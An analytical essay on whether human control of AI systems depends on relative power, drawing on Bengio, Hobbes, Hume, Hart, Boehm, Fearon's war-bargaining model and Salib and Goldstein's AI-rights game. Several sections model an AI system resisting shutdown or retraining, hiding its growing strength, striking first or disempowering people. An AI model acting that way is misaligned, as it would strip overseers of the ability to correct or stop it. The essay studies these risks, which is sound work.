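# Whether human control of AI systems depends on how powerful they are relative to humans

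## The claim and its terms

Human control of an AI system is people's ability to oversee it and to correct or stop it when it acts in unwanted ways. Some researchers doubt that people would keep this ability over a system far more powerful than themselves, and they argue that even a small flaw in such a system's goals could then do enormous harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, made this argument briefly in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in June 2023. He wrote the FAQ as a dialogue with a sceptic, and his ninth answer addresses the view that developers need only give an AI system an objective that specifies what people want.

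Bengio replies that nobody knows how to write that objective exactly, and that people do not agree about what it should contain. A measure that looked sound also tends to go wrong once a system optimises for it (economists call this Goodhart's law). So some gap will remain between what people intend and what the system pursues, and a difference in power or intelligence between the system and people is likely to amplify it. He thinks such gaps seldom have drastic results among people because most people have comparable intellects. When some people have hugely more power than others, things can end very badly for the weaker side, although many weak people can offset a stronger one by joining together, as they do in a democracy. He compares the problem to powerful corporations, which find more loopholes in the law than poorer ones do and lobby to change the law itself, and to human beings, who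 have driven other species to extinction because their goals differed.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI system, so a system will probably pursue something slightly different.
2. The harm from a given difference in goals grows with the power of the party pursuing them, relative to those who might resist it.
3. Among people, differences in goals do limited harm because most people are close in ability and because many weak people can combine against a strong one.
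4. When some people have become much more powerful than the rest, the rest have often suffered for it.
5. Some AI systems will become much more powerful than people, including people who combine.

Conclusion: a flaw in goals that people could live with in an equal could be disastrous in such a system.

The second premise carries most of the weight, and the third and fourth are there largely to support it.

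Evidence on the first premise comes from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of research for policymakers, describes an AI agent that learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making more of the answers correct. These cases show that training can give a system the wrong goals, but not how bad the error would be in a stronger system. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales's philosophical paper on what it would mean for AI systems to take power from people, mentions several ways in which the error might stay harmless. Developers' imperfect control over a system's goals might be enough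 to secure a minimal respect for people, or training might instil firm limits on the means that a system uses. The first premise therefore has to mean that the difference in goals left after training is of a kind that matters when the system is strong.

A clean test of the second premise would hold an agent's goals fixed and vary only its power. Mathematical models can do this exactly, and experiments on people or AI models can come close. Historical cases can't separate the two, because power may change the goals of those who hold it or attract people whose goals were already bad. The third premise explains why people restrain themselves, but they may do so out of affection, habit or respect for law, with equality playing a small part. Testing these explanations against each other requires cases in which a strong party had nothing to fear from a weak one. If the strong party behaved well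 anyway, as an army does when it obeys civilians who could not resist it, that counts against the argument. The evidence for the fourth premise is the record of very powerful rulers, including those who did little harm. The fifth premise depends partly on measuring what AI systems can do and what people let them do, and partly on a forecast.

Bengio also offers a rough formula that helps to place the argument. He asks readers for four probabilities. A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI system, one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a price that a midsize company could pay. B is the chance, given A, that someone deliberately sets such a system a catastrophic goal. C is the chance, given A, that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences protect people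 even so. The risk of catastrophe is then about

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The middle term is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. If, for illustration, every probability is one half, the product is about 19 per cent, and raising D alone to 0.9 brings it below 4 per cent. Relative power mainly affects D. Societies developed their protections against crime to deal with other humans, and Bengio thinks it is unclear how well those protections would work against a stronger intelligence.

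### Power, capability and granted power

Bengio's phrase "power or intelligence" joins two things that don't always occur together. A prisoner, for example, can be brilliant but have very little power.

Bales follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in defining power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Money is the clearest example, and force, access and influence also count. Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to bring things about, from power-over, the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over can be benign, as when a basketball coach has it over a team that consents to the training. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, which always leaves someone else in a worse position. One person can gain power-to while others gain it as well. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich, and better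 health lets other people do more.

The quick version of the argument therefore has a gap. It infers that people will lose power from the claim that AI systems will gain it, but that claim is about power-to, and the conclusion follows only from power-over. Bales thinks further claims could fill the gap, for example that AI systems would compete with people for limited resources, or would want to direct human labour and prevent human interference. He considers the existing case for the strongest of these claims speculative.

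Bales also raises a difficulty for the second premise. A weak system cannot subdue people, and an extremely strong one might have less reason to, since it might have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. The motive to dominate people may therefore peak between these extremes, in what he calls the Goldilocks zone. But a system with unlimited aims could also ruin people by taking the resources they live on, even if it had no interest in the people themselves. Harm from taking resources probably does keep growing with the gap in power, though harm from domination may not.

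The second premise concerns relative power, meaning how much power one party has compared with those who might resist it, alone or together.

Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, whatever its access to the outside world. Granted power is the access, permissions, money and authority that people give the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between a system's capabilities and its deployment environment. Three features of that environment affect the risk: how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, which channels the system can act through, and which actions it is authorised to take. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

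A system's capability can be hard to separate from its power. Bengio points out that a system skilled only in language might persuade or pay people to act for it, and so gain power that nobody meant to give it. Companies under competitive pressure may also loosen the limits on a system's power. Other writers answer that people can withhold power from a capable system. If they are right, the fifth premise does not follow from progress in capability alone.

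### Misalignment and control

When a task is delegated, the principal is the party that delegates it and the agent is the party that carries it out. For example, a manager acts as an agent for a shareholder, and an AI system can act as an agent for a company. Misalignment is a difference between what the agent pursues and what those it acts for want, so it is always misalignment with a particular party. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for that party to be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and a system could suit one of these while working against another.

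Definitions of control vary more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting the system when it acts in unwanted ways. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no agreed definition, and notes that some versions refer to control and others to oversight. The two differ because people can watch a system closely and still be unable to stop it.

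*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more broadly, as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and winning a fair lottery isn't control, because nobody can do it reliably. To be in control, a person or group must be able to set and revise goals; must sense what is happening, decide and intervene; must have "requisite variety", roughly enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and must keep the goals of its parts sufficiently aligned with one another.

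Control in this sense is about people's own lives and only indirectly about machines. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people made with AI tools. The courts become less able to do their job, though no AI system has gained control of anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a related category, passive loss of control, in which broad reliance on AI systems undermines human control without any system working against it. If the broad definition is right, fairly weak systems can cause a loss of control, so a gap in power is not necessary. Bengio's argument is about a narrower ability, to correct or stop a system that pursues something people do not want. From here on, "control" has that narrower meaning.

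### More powerful than whom?

An AI system may be more powerful than one person and still pose no special problem of control. Banks and police forces are also more powerful than one person, and people mostly live with them because individuals can call on courts, voters or the press. The comparison with one person matters more if a system deals with people one at a time. Bengio imagines such a system forming manipulative emotional ties with some people and hiring others, including criminals who would not know an AI system was paying them.

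Comparing an AI system's power with an organisation's is often the practical choice, because the company that runs a system is usually best placed to change it or switch it off. A system could be more powerful than its developer but still much weaker than a state.

For the worst outcomes, an AI system's power has to be compared with that of humans acting together, since Bengio's own account allows the weak to combine. The relevant comparison is with the coalition that would form in time, even if humanity as a whole might win easily, because humanity seldom acts together. When the sceptic in the FAQ suggests unplugging a dangerous system, Bengio replies that the system might gain power quickly or without anyone noticing, that it might exist in many copies, and that people who depended on its services might resist.

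The balance of power also depends on other AI systems. Bengio agrees that a large and diverse set of safe systems of comparable intelligence should help against a rogue one. He worries most about an algorithmic improvement that lifts one system far above humans or far above every other AI system. Bales adds that people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and that even inferior ones might narrow the gap. If several systems were competing, people could ally with some against others. But AI systems might also have better ways to cooperate with one another than with people, and then humanity's power would have to be compared with that of the whole group.

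All of this assumes that the AI system itself holds the power. Bales distinguishes this from a case where a group of people uses AI systems to seize power over everyone else. In that second case, the systems may be perfectly obedient, and the misalignment is between the people who control them and the public. The history of autocrats applies quite directly to these people, but only by analogy to an AI system with its own goals. The remedies also differ, because making AI systems more obedient helps against a system that pursues its own goals but strengthens people trying to seize power.

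### Force, incentive and shared goals

A principal can get an agent to comply through force, incentives or shared goals. Force includes physical restraint, removing access and shutting the agent down, and it depends directly on who is stronger. Incentives depend on relative power less directly. A reward works only if the agent cannot take it without complying, and a threat works only if the principal can carry it out. Bales observes that AI systems might prefer trade to force when a fight would bring heavy losses or its outcome would be uncertain. Both conditions become less likely as the gap in power grows.

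Shared goals differ from force and incentives because a principal whose agent shares its goals does not need to overpower it, and the two do not obviously need to be equals. The agent may follow direct orders or act on what its principal intends. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats direct orders as explicit control and places control by intention among the intermediate forms, where developers must trade safety against control. In either case, relative power can still matter through the first premise. If the agent shares its principal's goals only in part, the principal needs force or incentives where their goals differ, and a gap in power would amplify those differences. Perhaps the hardest question the argument raises is how closely the goals must match, and whether they must match more closely as the agent gets stronger.

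Ordinary cases seldom help answer the question, because they mix the three methods. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that sets its drivers' routes and schedules, relies on incentives, and needs drivers who themselves aim to arrive on time. It can presumably also dismiss them. When the parcels arrive, it is hard to tell which of these was responsible.

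## How rough equality lets people restrain one another

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes begins his account of life without government from the idea that people keep one another in check because they are close in strength. He grants that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but argues that these differences matter little because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in mind, since prudence comes from experience and equal time gives everyone about the same amount of it. He makes an exception for science, which very few people have. Hobbes also counts friends and reputation as power, so an alliance is itself a form of power.

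He argues that this equality leads to war. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they can't both have, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to join forces and take it, and the new owners then face the same danger from the next group. Since nobody can be safe by waiting, it is reasonable to strike first and keep subduing people until no one left is strong enough to be a threat. The power to combine, which protects the weak in Bengio's argument, helps attackers here as much as defenders.

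In Hobbes's view, fear of death and hope of a comfortable life make people want to escape the state of nature. They can see by reasoning that each of them should give up the right to take whatever they can, provided that the others do the same. But people keep their promises only when they fear the consequences of breaking them, so they need a common power that can frighten all of them. According to the summary in the textbook edition Macmillan's *Leviathan*, people surrender their personal rights to a sovereign with absolute power in return for protection.

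In Hobbes's account, equality makes people dangerous to one another, and they become safe by creating a party much stronger than any of them. This is awkward for the claim that equality keeps people safe. Hobbes sees that sovereigns also threaten one another, and he compares them to gladiators with their weapons pointed. But he thinks their subjects can still work and prosper, which people without a government cannot. He writes little in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* about what protects subjects from the sovereign, though even a sovereign depends on people who obey.

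### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), doubts that a war of all against all ever took place, since people are born into families, where they learn some rules of conduct. He asks where justice comes from, meaning mainly the rules about property and promises. He answers that people have these rules because they are useful, and tests this by changing one condition of life at a time. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would need promises or fences. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will save them. A good man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself with any sword he can find, because his own respect for the rules no longer protects anyone.

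Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing against our will. Our dealings with them would not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality". They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our kindness would protect them.

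Hume says that this is plainly our situation with animals, and he adds two human cases that fit less neatly. He writes that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same position toward them. They threw off the restraints of justice and "even of humanity", so the kindness that was supposed to protect the weak failed too. The other case is women, whom men in many nations have kept in something like slavery. Men in every country have the bodily force to maintain this if they stand together, but Hume writes that women are commonly able to break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion and win a share of the rights. His explanation is condescending, but it describes how a weaker party can gain ground without becoming stronger, by dividing the stronger one.

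Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion about justice. On a view associated with Immanuel Kant, any rational being has a claim to respect, however weak it is, and Hume himself stipulates that his creatures are rational. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offers a version of the reply in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He writes that it would offend principles that all modern states at least profess to deny basic protections to any class of human beings who are willing to accept the same restrictions. The test here is willingness to follow the rules, and strength does not come into it. Hume's creatures, if we extend the principle beyond human beings, could pass. They could keep promises and leave other people's property alone, even though they could not make anyone else do so. (Infants could not pass, so a full defence of the powerless needs some further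 ground, such as their capacity to suffer.)

Hume could answer that humanity, in the sense of kindness, already covers such cases. The disagreement still has practical consequences, because when people stop being kind to a creature, they wrong it only if it has a claim of justice.

The reply is about what the strong owe, however, and is little help in predicting what they will do. Hart acknowledges this, observing that slave owners could be very sensitive to one another's interests while losing the sense that slaves were human beings at all. In his example from *Huckleberry Finn*, Aunt Sally hears that a steamboat explosion killed a black man and is relieved that nobody was hurt. A moral code can restrain how the strong treat the weak only if the code covers the weak too. If it does, and the strong sincerely hold it, their restraint need not depend on anyone's power to resist. This possibility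 would be the most damaging to Bengio's second premise.

### Why Hart thinks equality makes law possible

Hart's argument starts from the modest assumption that people want to survive. He then asks what rules any society needs, given some obvious facts about people. They are vulnerable to attack, they care about others only to a limited degree, they need things that are scarce, and they are not always far-sighted or strong-willed. They are also approximately equal, by which he means that nobody is powerful enough to dominate the others without help "for more than a short period", since even the strongest person has to sleep.

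When people are roughly equal, restraint is a good bargain because each gives up the chance to attack others and gains some safety from attack. Hart asks what would change if a few people were immensely stronger than the rest and needed less sleep. Those few might have much to gain from aggression and little from compromise.

Rough equality also makes it possible to enforce rules. Some people will always want the protection of the rules without obeying them, so Hart thinks submitting to rules that no organisation enforces would be folly, except in very small and closely knit societies. Enforcement can work because the people who cooperate voluntarily are normally stronger together than any likely combination of offenders. If some offenders were vastly more powerful than others, they might outmatch all the supporters of the law, and trying to punish them would be at least as dangerous as leaving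 them alone. The weak would then have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. Hart expects that several strong men would emerge, each with his own dependants, and that fear of defeat might keep an uneasy peace between them. He thinks relations between states have long been rather like this, with law confined to matters that no state considers vital.

Hobbes and Hart both begin from rough equality, but Hobbes emphasises that anyone can hurt you, while Hart emphasises that it is worth coming to terms with anyone. Both conclude that people need organised force, but Hart's enforcer relies on the voluntary support of enough people, so it does not have to be stronger than everybody combined. Hart is also more worried about the result. He writes that courts and officials bring great gains but create a central power that can oppress people whose support it does not need, which a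 simpler society without them could not do in the same way.

The three philosophers also set different standards for equality. Hobbes requires only that the weak can kill the strong. Hume's creatures fall short because they can't do anything that the strong would mind, and Hart asks whether one person could keep the others down without help. A ruler who is much richer and better armed than his servants might count as their equal by Hobbes's standard if they cook his food, since they could poison him. All three arguments fit better with a threshold, and none implies that harm rises steadily with every increase in relative power. With a threshold, a growing gap changes fairly little until the weak can no longer do anything that the strong would mind, and then it changes a great deal. Bengio's second premise would still hold in that form, but it would give less reason to worry about moderate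 differences in power.

### Followers who dominate their leaders

Hobbes believed that many peoples in America lived without government beyond the family, and that their lives were brutish as a result. Anthropologists have since studied many societies without a sovereign, and some are strikingly equal. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm pointed out that this equality is puzzling, because the African great apes have marked dominance hierarchies, and so do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states. If our ancestors were hierarchical and most of their recent descendants are too, it is not obvious how the nomadic foragers in between came to live without bosses.

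The usual explanations for egalitarian societies were ecological or social conditions that produced equality without anyone intending it. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, objected that egalitarian behaviour occurs in many different environments and kinds of society. From a large cross-cultural survey, he concluded that members of these societies create equality on purpose. They share an ethos that disapproves of hierarchy, and especially of bossy leaders, and they act on it together. In his view, these societies do have a hierarchy, but the followers dominate the leaders, so he calls it a reverse dominance hierarchy. His evidence came from egalitarian societies that still exist, including some that do not live by foraging.

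*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, a later work on the same theme, lists the sanctions in the anthropological record: criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and even assassination. Most of these don't require much strength. Ridicule lowers a leader's standing somewhat, at little risk to the person who laughs. Disobedience makes orders ineffective, and desertion leaves the leader without followers. Hobbes's point about stealth and alliance applies most directly to killing, and the knowledge that it could happen presumably makes the milder sanctions more effective.

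In Boehm's account, people do all this while still wanting to dominate. He later wrote that humans are just as inclined to hierarchy and status rivalry as the other apes. According to a summary of his argument from SIUE, a university in Illinois, people follow the rule of dominating if they can but avoiding being dominated at all costs. Since most people cannot expect to come out on top, most of them gain by joining forces against anyone who tries. Boehm thought that such an arrangement must contain a potentially explosive political tension, and that theories about the origin of states should take this tension into account.

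If Boehm is right, Hobbes was wrong to think that only an overwhelming common power can restrain people who are equals. Hart had already made an exception for very small, closely knit societies, which Boehm's evidence fits best. But that evidence is about bossiness, so it doesn't show that life without a sovereign was peaceful. A band could be very good at stopping would-be chiefs and still have plenty of murders over other things.

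Other scholars resisted Boehm's thesis at first. He says many had preferred to think of early humans as naturally equal, with no dominance to reverse. He also says his view later became widely accepted, but he is not a neutral judge of that.

A survey of egalitarian societies can show how people in them treat upstarts, but not that this treatment keeps the societies equal. Showing that would require knowing how often people in unequal societies tried the same sanctions and failed. Garfield, Wrangham and Glowacki coded records of punishment in a broader sample of 131 largely non-industrial societies, but the offences they coded were adultery, rape, cowardice in war and violations concerning religion and food. They did not include bullying by leaders, so the study does not test Boehm's claim directly.

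It is also unclear how equal these societies were. *Hail Christopher Boehm*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, quotes Boehm as saying that there were no dominators "outside the family". The family is quite a large exception, especially for wives. A sceptical reader of the post objects that some men in small-scale societies had far more children than others, that violent men often had more, and that Australian Aboriginal societies were mostly polygamous. The reader had not read Boehm's book and gives no figures. Still, the objection suggests that men could be equal in politics but very unequal in other ways, and that the alliance of equals may have left women out.

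*Dominance in humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) reviews several further reasons people are hard to dominate. Some social norms suppress aggression, and some make it easier to leave an unequal group. Leaving lets people escape a bully without fighting, but only if they have somewhere else to go. The paper also distinguishes dominance from prestige, the status that people freely give to someone with useful knowledge or skill. An admired hunter may have a good deal of influence without coercing anyone. This makes societies with weak leaders harder to interpret, since their members might be restraining ambitious men or just following people they respect.

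### Weapons as equalisers

Zeng and colleagues also list projectile weapons among the things that make it harder for one person to dominate others. A much stronger man usually wins a fight with bare hands, so attacking him is a serious risk. A spear or an arrow lets a weaker person kill from a distance, and a group can do it with less danger to each member. Easily obtained weapons therefore bring Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest closer to true.

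*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an internet forum, describes one standard account of how military technology led to the rise of democracy. Heavily trained armoured horsemen were expensive, and autocracies could supply them more easily than democracies could. Gunpowder then returned the advantage to large numbers of ordinary men, and a knight in his castle could no longer count on putting down a peasant revolt. The essay gives no sources for this account and mentions two competing explanations: democracies can raise more in taxes because citizens feel that the state is theirs, and they avoid civil wars because a movement strong enough to win one can usually win an election.

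History doesn't fit well with the idea that widespread weapons lead to shared rule. One commenter on the essay points out that longbowmen, pikemen and gunpowder challenged mounted knights from about 1200, and convincingly by about 1500, and asks why democracy didn't follow. People also still had spears and bows when chiefdoms and kingdoms arose. Boehm reckons that humans have trended towards hierarchy for more than five thousand years, with some successful reversals in the last few centuries. People had effective weapons throughout that time, so widespread weapons can't be enough for shared rule, though they might still make it easier where other conditions are right.

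Another commenter thinks the theory has the facts backwards. In this view, cheap, interchangeable soldiers have little bargaining power because a ruler can replace them. Shared rule arises when the best soldiers come from a trained class that is too large to bribe one by one and wealthy and educated enough to organise. The commenter gives the heavy infantry of Athens as an example, and someone else adds the skilled rowers of its warships, who were mostly men of the middle and lower classes. If this is right, these men gained a share in government because the city needed them and could not easily replace them. Even then, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the residents of Athens were citizens.

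The commenters also argue about whether future rulers will need people at all. The essay suggests that robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that states might produce weapons without popular support. A critic replies that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or drive out everyone who lived there.

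Hart raised a similar question about states in 1961, asking whether atomic weapons, once every state could have them, would make up for the great inequalities between states and allow something closer to ordinary criminal law among them. He did not try to answer it.

### Strength, alliance and moral feeling

Equal strength, the ability to combine and shared moral feeling all appear in these accounts, and they are hard to pull apart. Some simple arithmetic helps. Suppose that one party is as strong as *S* ordinary people, that it lives among *n* of them, and that a share *f* of those would actually join forces against it. If strengths simply add up, the group can restrain the strong party when

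*f* × *n* > *S*.

In a band of thirty people where half would join in, the group can hold anyone weaker than fifteen of its members. If everybody joins, it can hold anyone weaker than thirty, and beyond that point no amount of solidarity helps. (Strengths do not really add up like this. A single spear thrown at a sleeping man may be enough, which is much of the reason why weapons matter.)

Equal strength keeps *S* low, but it does not make people act together, and Hobbes expects war when nobody can rely on anyone else. Hart observes that a master group can hold down a larger subject group if the masters have discipline and the means of coercion and their victims cannot organise. The victims are no weaker as individuals, so among human beings, the ability to combine seems to matter more than equality between individuals.

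Moral feeling plays a large part in people's ability to act together against a bully. Boehm suggests that bullying was probably the first behaviour human groups treated as a moral offence, and that language mattered because it let them define the offence and keep track of who committed it. People who already agree on what counts as bullying can act against it quickly, and each can expect the others to help. Moral feeling can also restrain people without any alliance. Both Hume and Hart say that people with unlimited goodwill would need no rules of justice, and Hume thought that families sometimes come close. But in his other examples, goodwill failed where the gap in strength was large. We can't tell from these cases whether power destroyed the feeling or the strong had never felt it towards those particular people.

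A strong party can also escape restraint without growing stronger, by reducing the share *f* of people who would join against it. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the old method of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, so that the police are less likely to side with those people.

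## Agreements between parties of unequal strength

A much stronger party and a weaker one can still make a deal, because both would lose something in a fight. Political scientists who study war have worked out what terms such a deal could have and when it would fail. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, reasoned that because war is destructive, two states that know roughly how a war would end ought to do better by agreeing on that result in advance. He showed that under very broad conditions, there are settlements that both sides would prefer to a fight.

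The simplest version has two sides, A and B, who both want something worth 1, such as a territory. A would win a fight with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* by fighting, whether or not it wins. A can therefore expect *p* − *c* from a fight and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*, so both do better from any split that gives A more than *p* − *c* and less than *p* + *c*. If they are equally strong and *c* is 0.1, A's share can be anything between 0.4 and 0.6. If A would win with probability 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 but is just as wide, so unequal strength alone changes the terms of a deal without preventing one.

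This is not much comfort to B. If A's chance of winning is 0.95, B would do better to hand over everything than to fight. Even Hume's powerless creatures could have an agreement with us in this sense. B's share also falls steadily as A gets stronger, without the threshold that the arguments of Hobbes, Hume and Hart suggest. If A is an AI system that wants the same resources as people for different purposes, people lose more with each increase in its strength, even if nobody fights. That supports the gradual form of Bengio's second premise, at least where the two sides want things that they can't both have.

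Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states fight even when there is a deal both would prefer. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and gains by exaggerating. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and each expects to lose 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute by fighting. A will not take less than 0.7 of it and B will not give more than 0.6, so they fight. The other reason is that a side may be unable to make a credible promise to keep the deal later.

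### When the balance is about to shift

Suppose that A and B divide the prize once in each of two periods, and that a fight in the first period decides who gets it in both. A would win that fight with probability 0.8, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Fighting in the first period therefore gives A an expected payoff of 0.7 per period, or 1.4 in total.

But B is growing, and its chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.9 by the second period. It could then get 0.8 by fighting, so it will accept no less, which leaves A at most 0.2. Even if B gives up the whole prize in the first period, A gets at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 from peace, which is less than it would get by fighting now.

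Both sides lose by this. B gets only 0.2 in all from a fight in the first period, so it would gladly let A have everything now and promise it half the prize later. That would give A 1.5 and B 0.5. But when the second period comes, B can get 0.8 by fighting and has no reason to settle for half, and A knows this in advance. This is the commitment problem: a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it is strong enough to break it. (Rulers have the same problem with armies that could overthrow them.)

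If B's chance will rise only to 0.5, A can get up to 0.6 in the second period. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 to A, so a deal is possible. With these numbers, a deal remains possible as long as B's chance rises no higher than 0.7. B can therefore overtake A without giving it a reason to fight, provided that B does not get too far ahead before they bargain again. Higher costs of fighting also make a deal easier to reach. If fighting cost each side 0.2 a period, A would get 1.2 from fighting now and up to 1.3 from peace, even with B's chance rising to 0.9.

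Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things that can't be divided are also commitment problems. The two sides could draw lots, weighted by their chances of winning a fight, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser may then prefer to fight. Shutting down an AI system looks like such a dispute, since the system either runs or it doesn't. People could offer to run it again later, but the system would have to trust them to do so.

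If an AI system is gaining strength, people are side A in the model. The system can promise to leave them a fair share, but they could not enforce that promise later, so the model implies that they should fight while they are still the stronger side. This is less drastic than it sounds, because fighting a weak software system may only mean switching it off, an ordinary use of control. But a system that expects people to do this has a reason to hide how strong it is becoming, or to act first if it can.

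Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that deals work only when neither side can be confident enough of defeating the other. He thinks such a balance is far from certain with a superintelligent AI system. Taken literally, his claim about deals goes further than the bargaining model. In that model, a side that is 99 per cent sure of winning still gains by settling if it would suffer any losses in a fight. But a side that is nearly certain to win can often do so with few losses, and then the weaker side has hardly anything to bargain with.

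Bengio also argues that a system with a goal of self-preservation might control people or get rid of them so that they could never turn it off. A system with robots to do its physical work would not need people, and leaving them alone would carry the risk that they turn it off one day. If that risk is worse for the system than a fight would be, it will prefer to fight even if people offer it everything they have. This depends on the system caring about its survival, which Bengio thinks could happen because someone gives it that goal on purpose or because surviving helps it achieve other goals.

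### Salib and Goldstein's game

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think a change in the law could make peace between people and AI systems more likely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they sort AI systems into three levels of power. People can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals. Their example is GPT-4, which its owner could turn off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Their proposal concerns moderate-power systems, which are roughly as capable as people, with a wide margin either way. Such a system has some chance of escaping control but would risk a good deal in an all-out conflict.

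Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the law lets the company delete or retrain the old one. A system can't achieve its goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and the government will take the owner's side, which gives the system a reason to act against people in general. The company benefits from switching the system off, but other people bear most of the risk of retaliation.

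Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI system attacks by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The table lists the AI system's payoff first.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
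| **AI system ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI system each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can.

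This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which reflects assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that striking is better than being struck, and that destruction is greatest when both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce other games, some of them easier to escape, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to resolve. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that takes up their game, accepts that conflict is the default without new laws or institutions. It adds that hardly anyone else has formally modelled dealings between people and such AI systems, so there are few other sets of payoffs to compare with Salib and Goldstein's.

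One response is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make them work, but would have to treat them less badly. In Salib and Goldstein's version, an AI system that obeys then gets 1,500 and the people who exploit it get 3,500, and neither side wants to change course. But this arrangement is fragile. The AI system must get more than 1,000, or it will attack, and people must keep more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting it, which leaves it free to attack them. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could satisfy both conditions. The promise is also hard to believe, because whatever the AI system gains from it, people lose. And if people expect the system to grow stronger, they have a reason to break their promise and strike early, as A does in the example.

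### Contracts, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make enforceable contracts. Without a court, a buyer and a seller are in a small prisoner's dilemma. Whoever performs first risks getting nothing in return, so they don't trade, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 each would have gotten from an honest exchange. A court that makes cheats pay removes the temptation to cheat. An AI system could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Salib and Goldstein would also give AI systems a right to own property, since otherwise anyone could take what a system had earned, and a right to sue people who harm it or its property. Corporations already have these rights.

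A contract in which people and AI systems agreed not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a breach would leave no court to sue in and perhaps nobody to sue. Courts can enforce small trades, though, and trades can go on indefinitely. At 3 a trade, each side has earned more than the 5,000 from a successful attack after 1,667 trades. The game then looks like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
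|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI system trades** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack, so peace is possible but not guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein argue that a change in the law would help each side predict what the other will do. They would grant the rights early, to systems that people could still exploit, because giving up some of the gains from exploitation would show good faith. They respond to the objection that such a grant would be hard to reverse by arguing that people would quickly unite against AI systems after a frightening attack, whatever rights the systems had.

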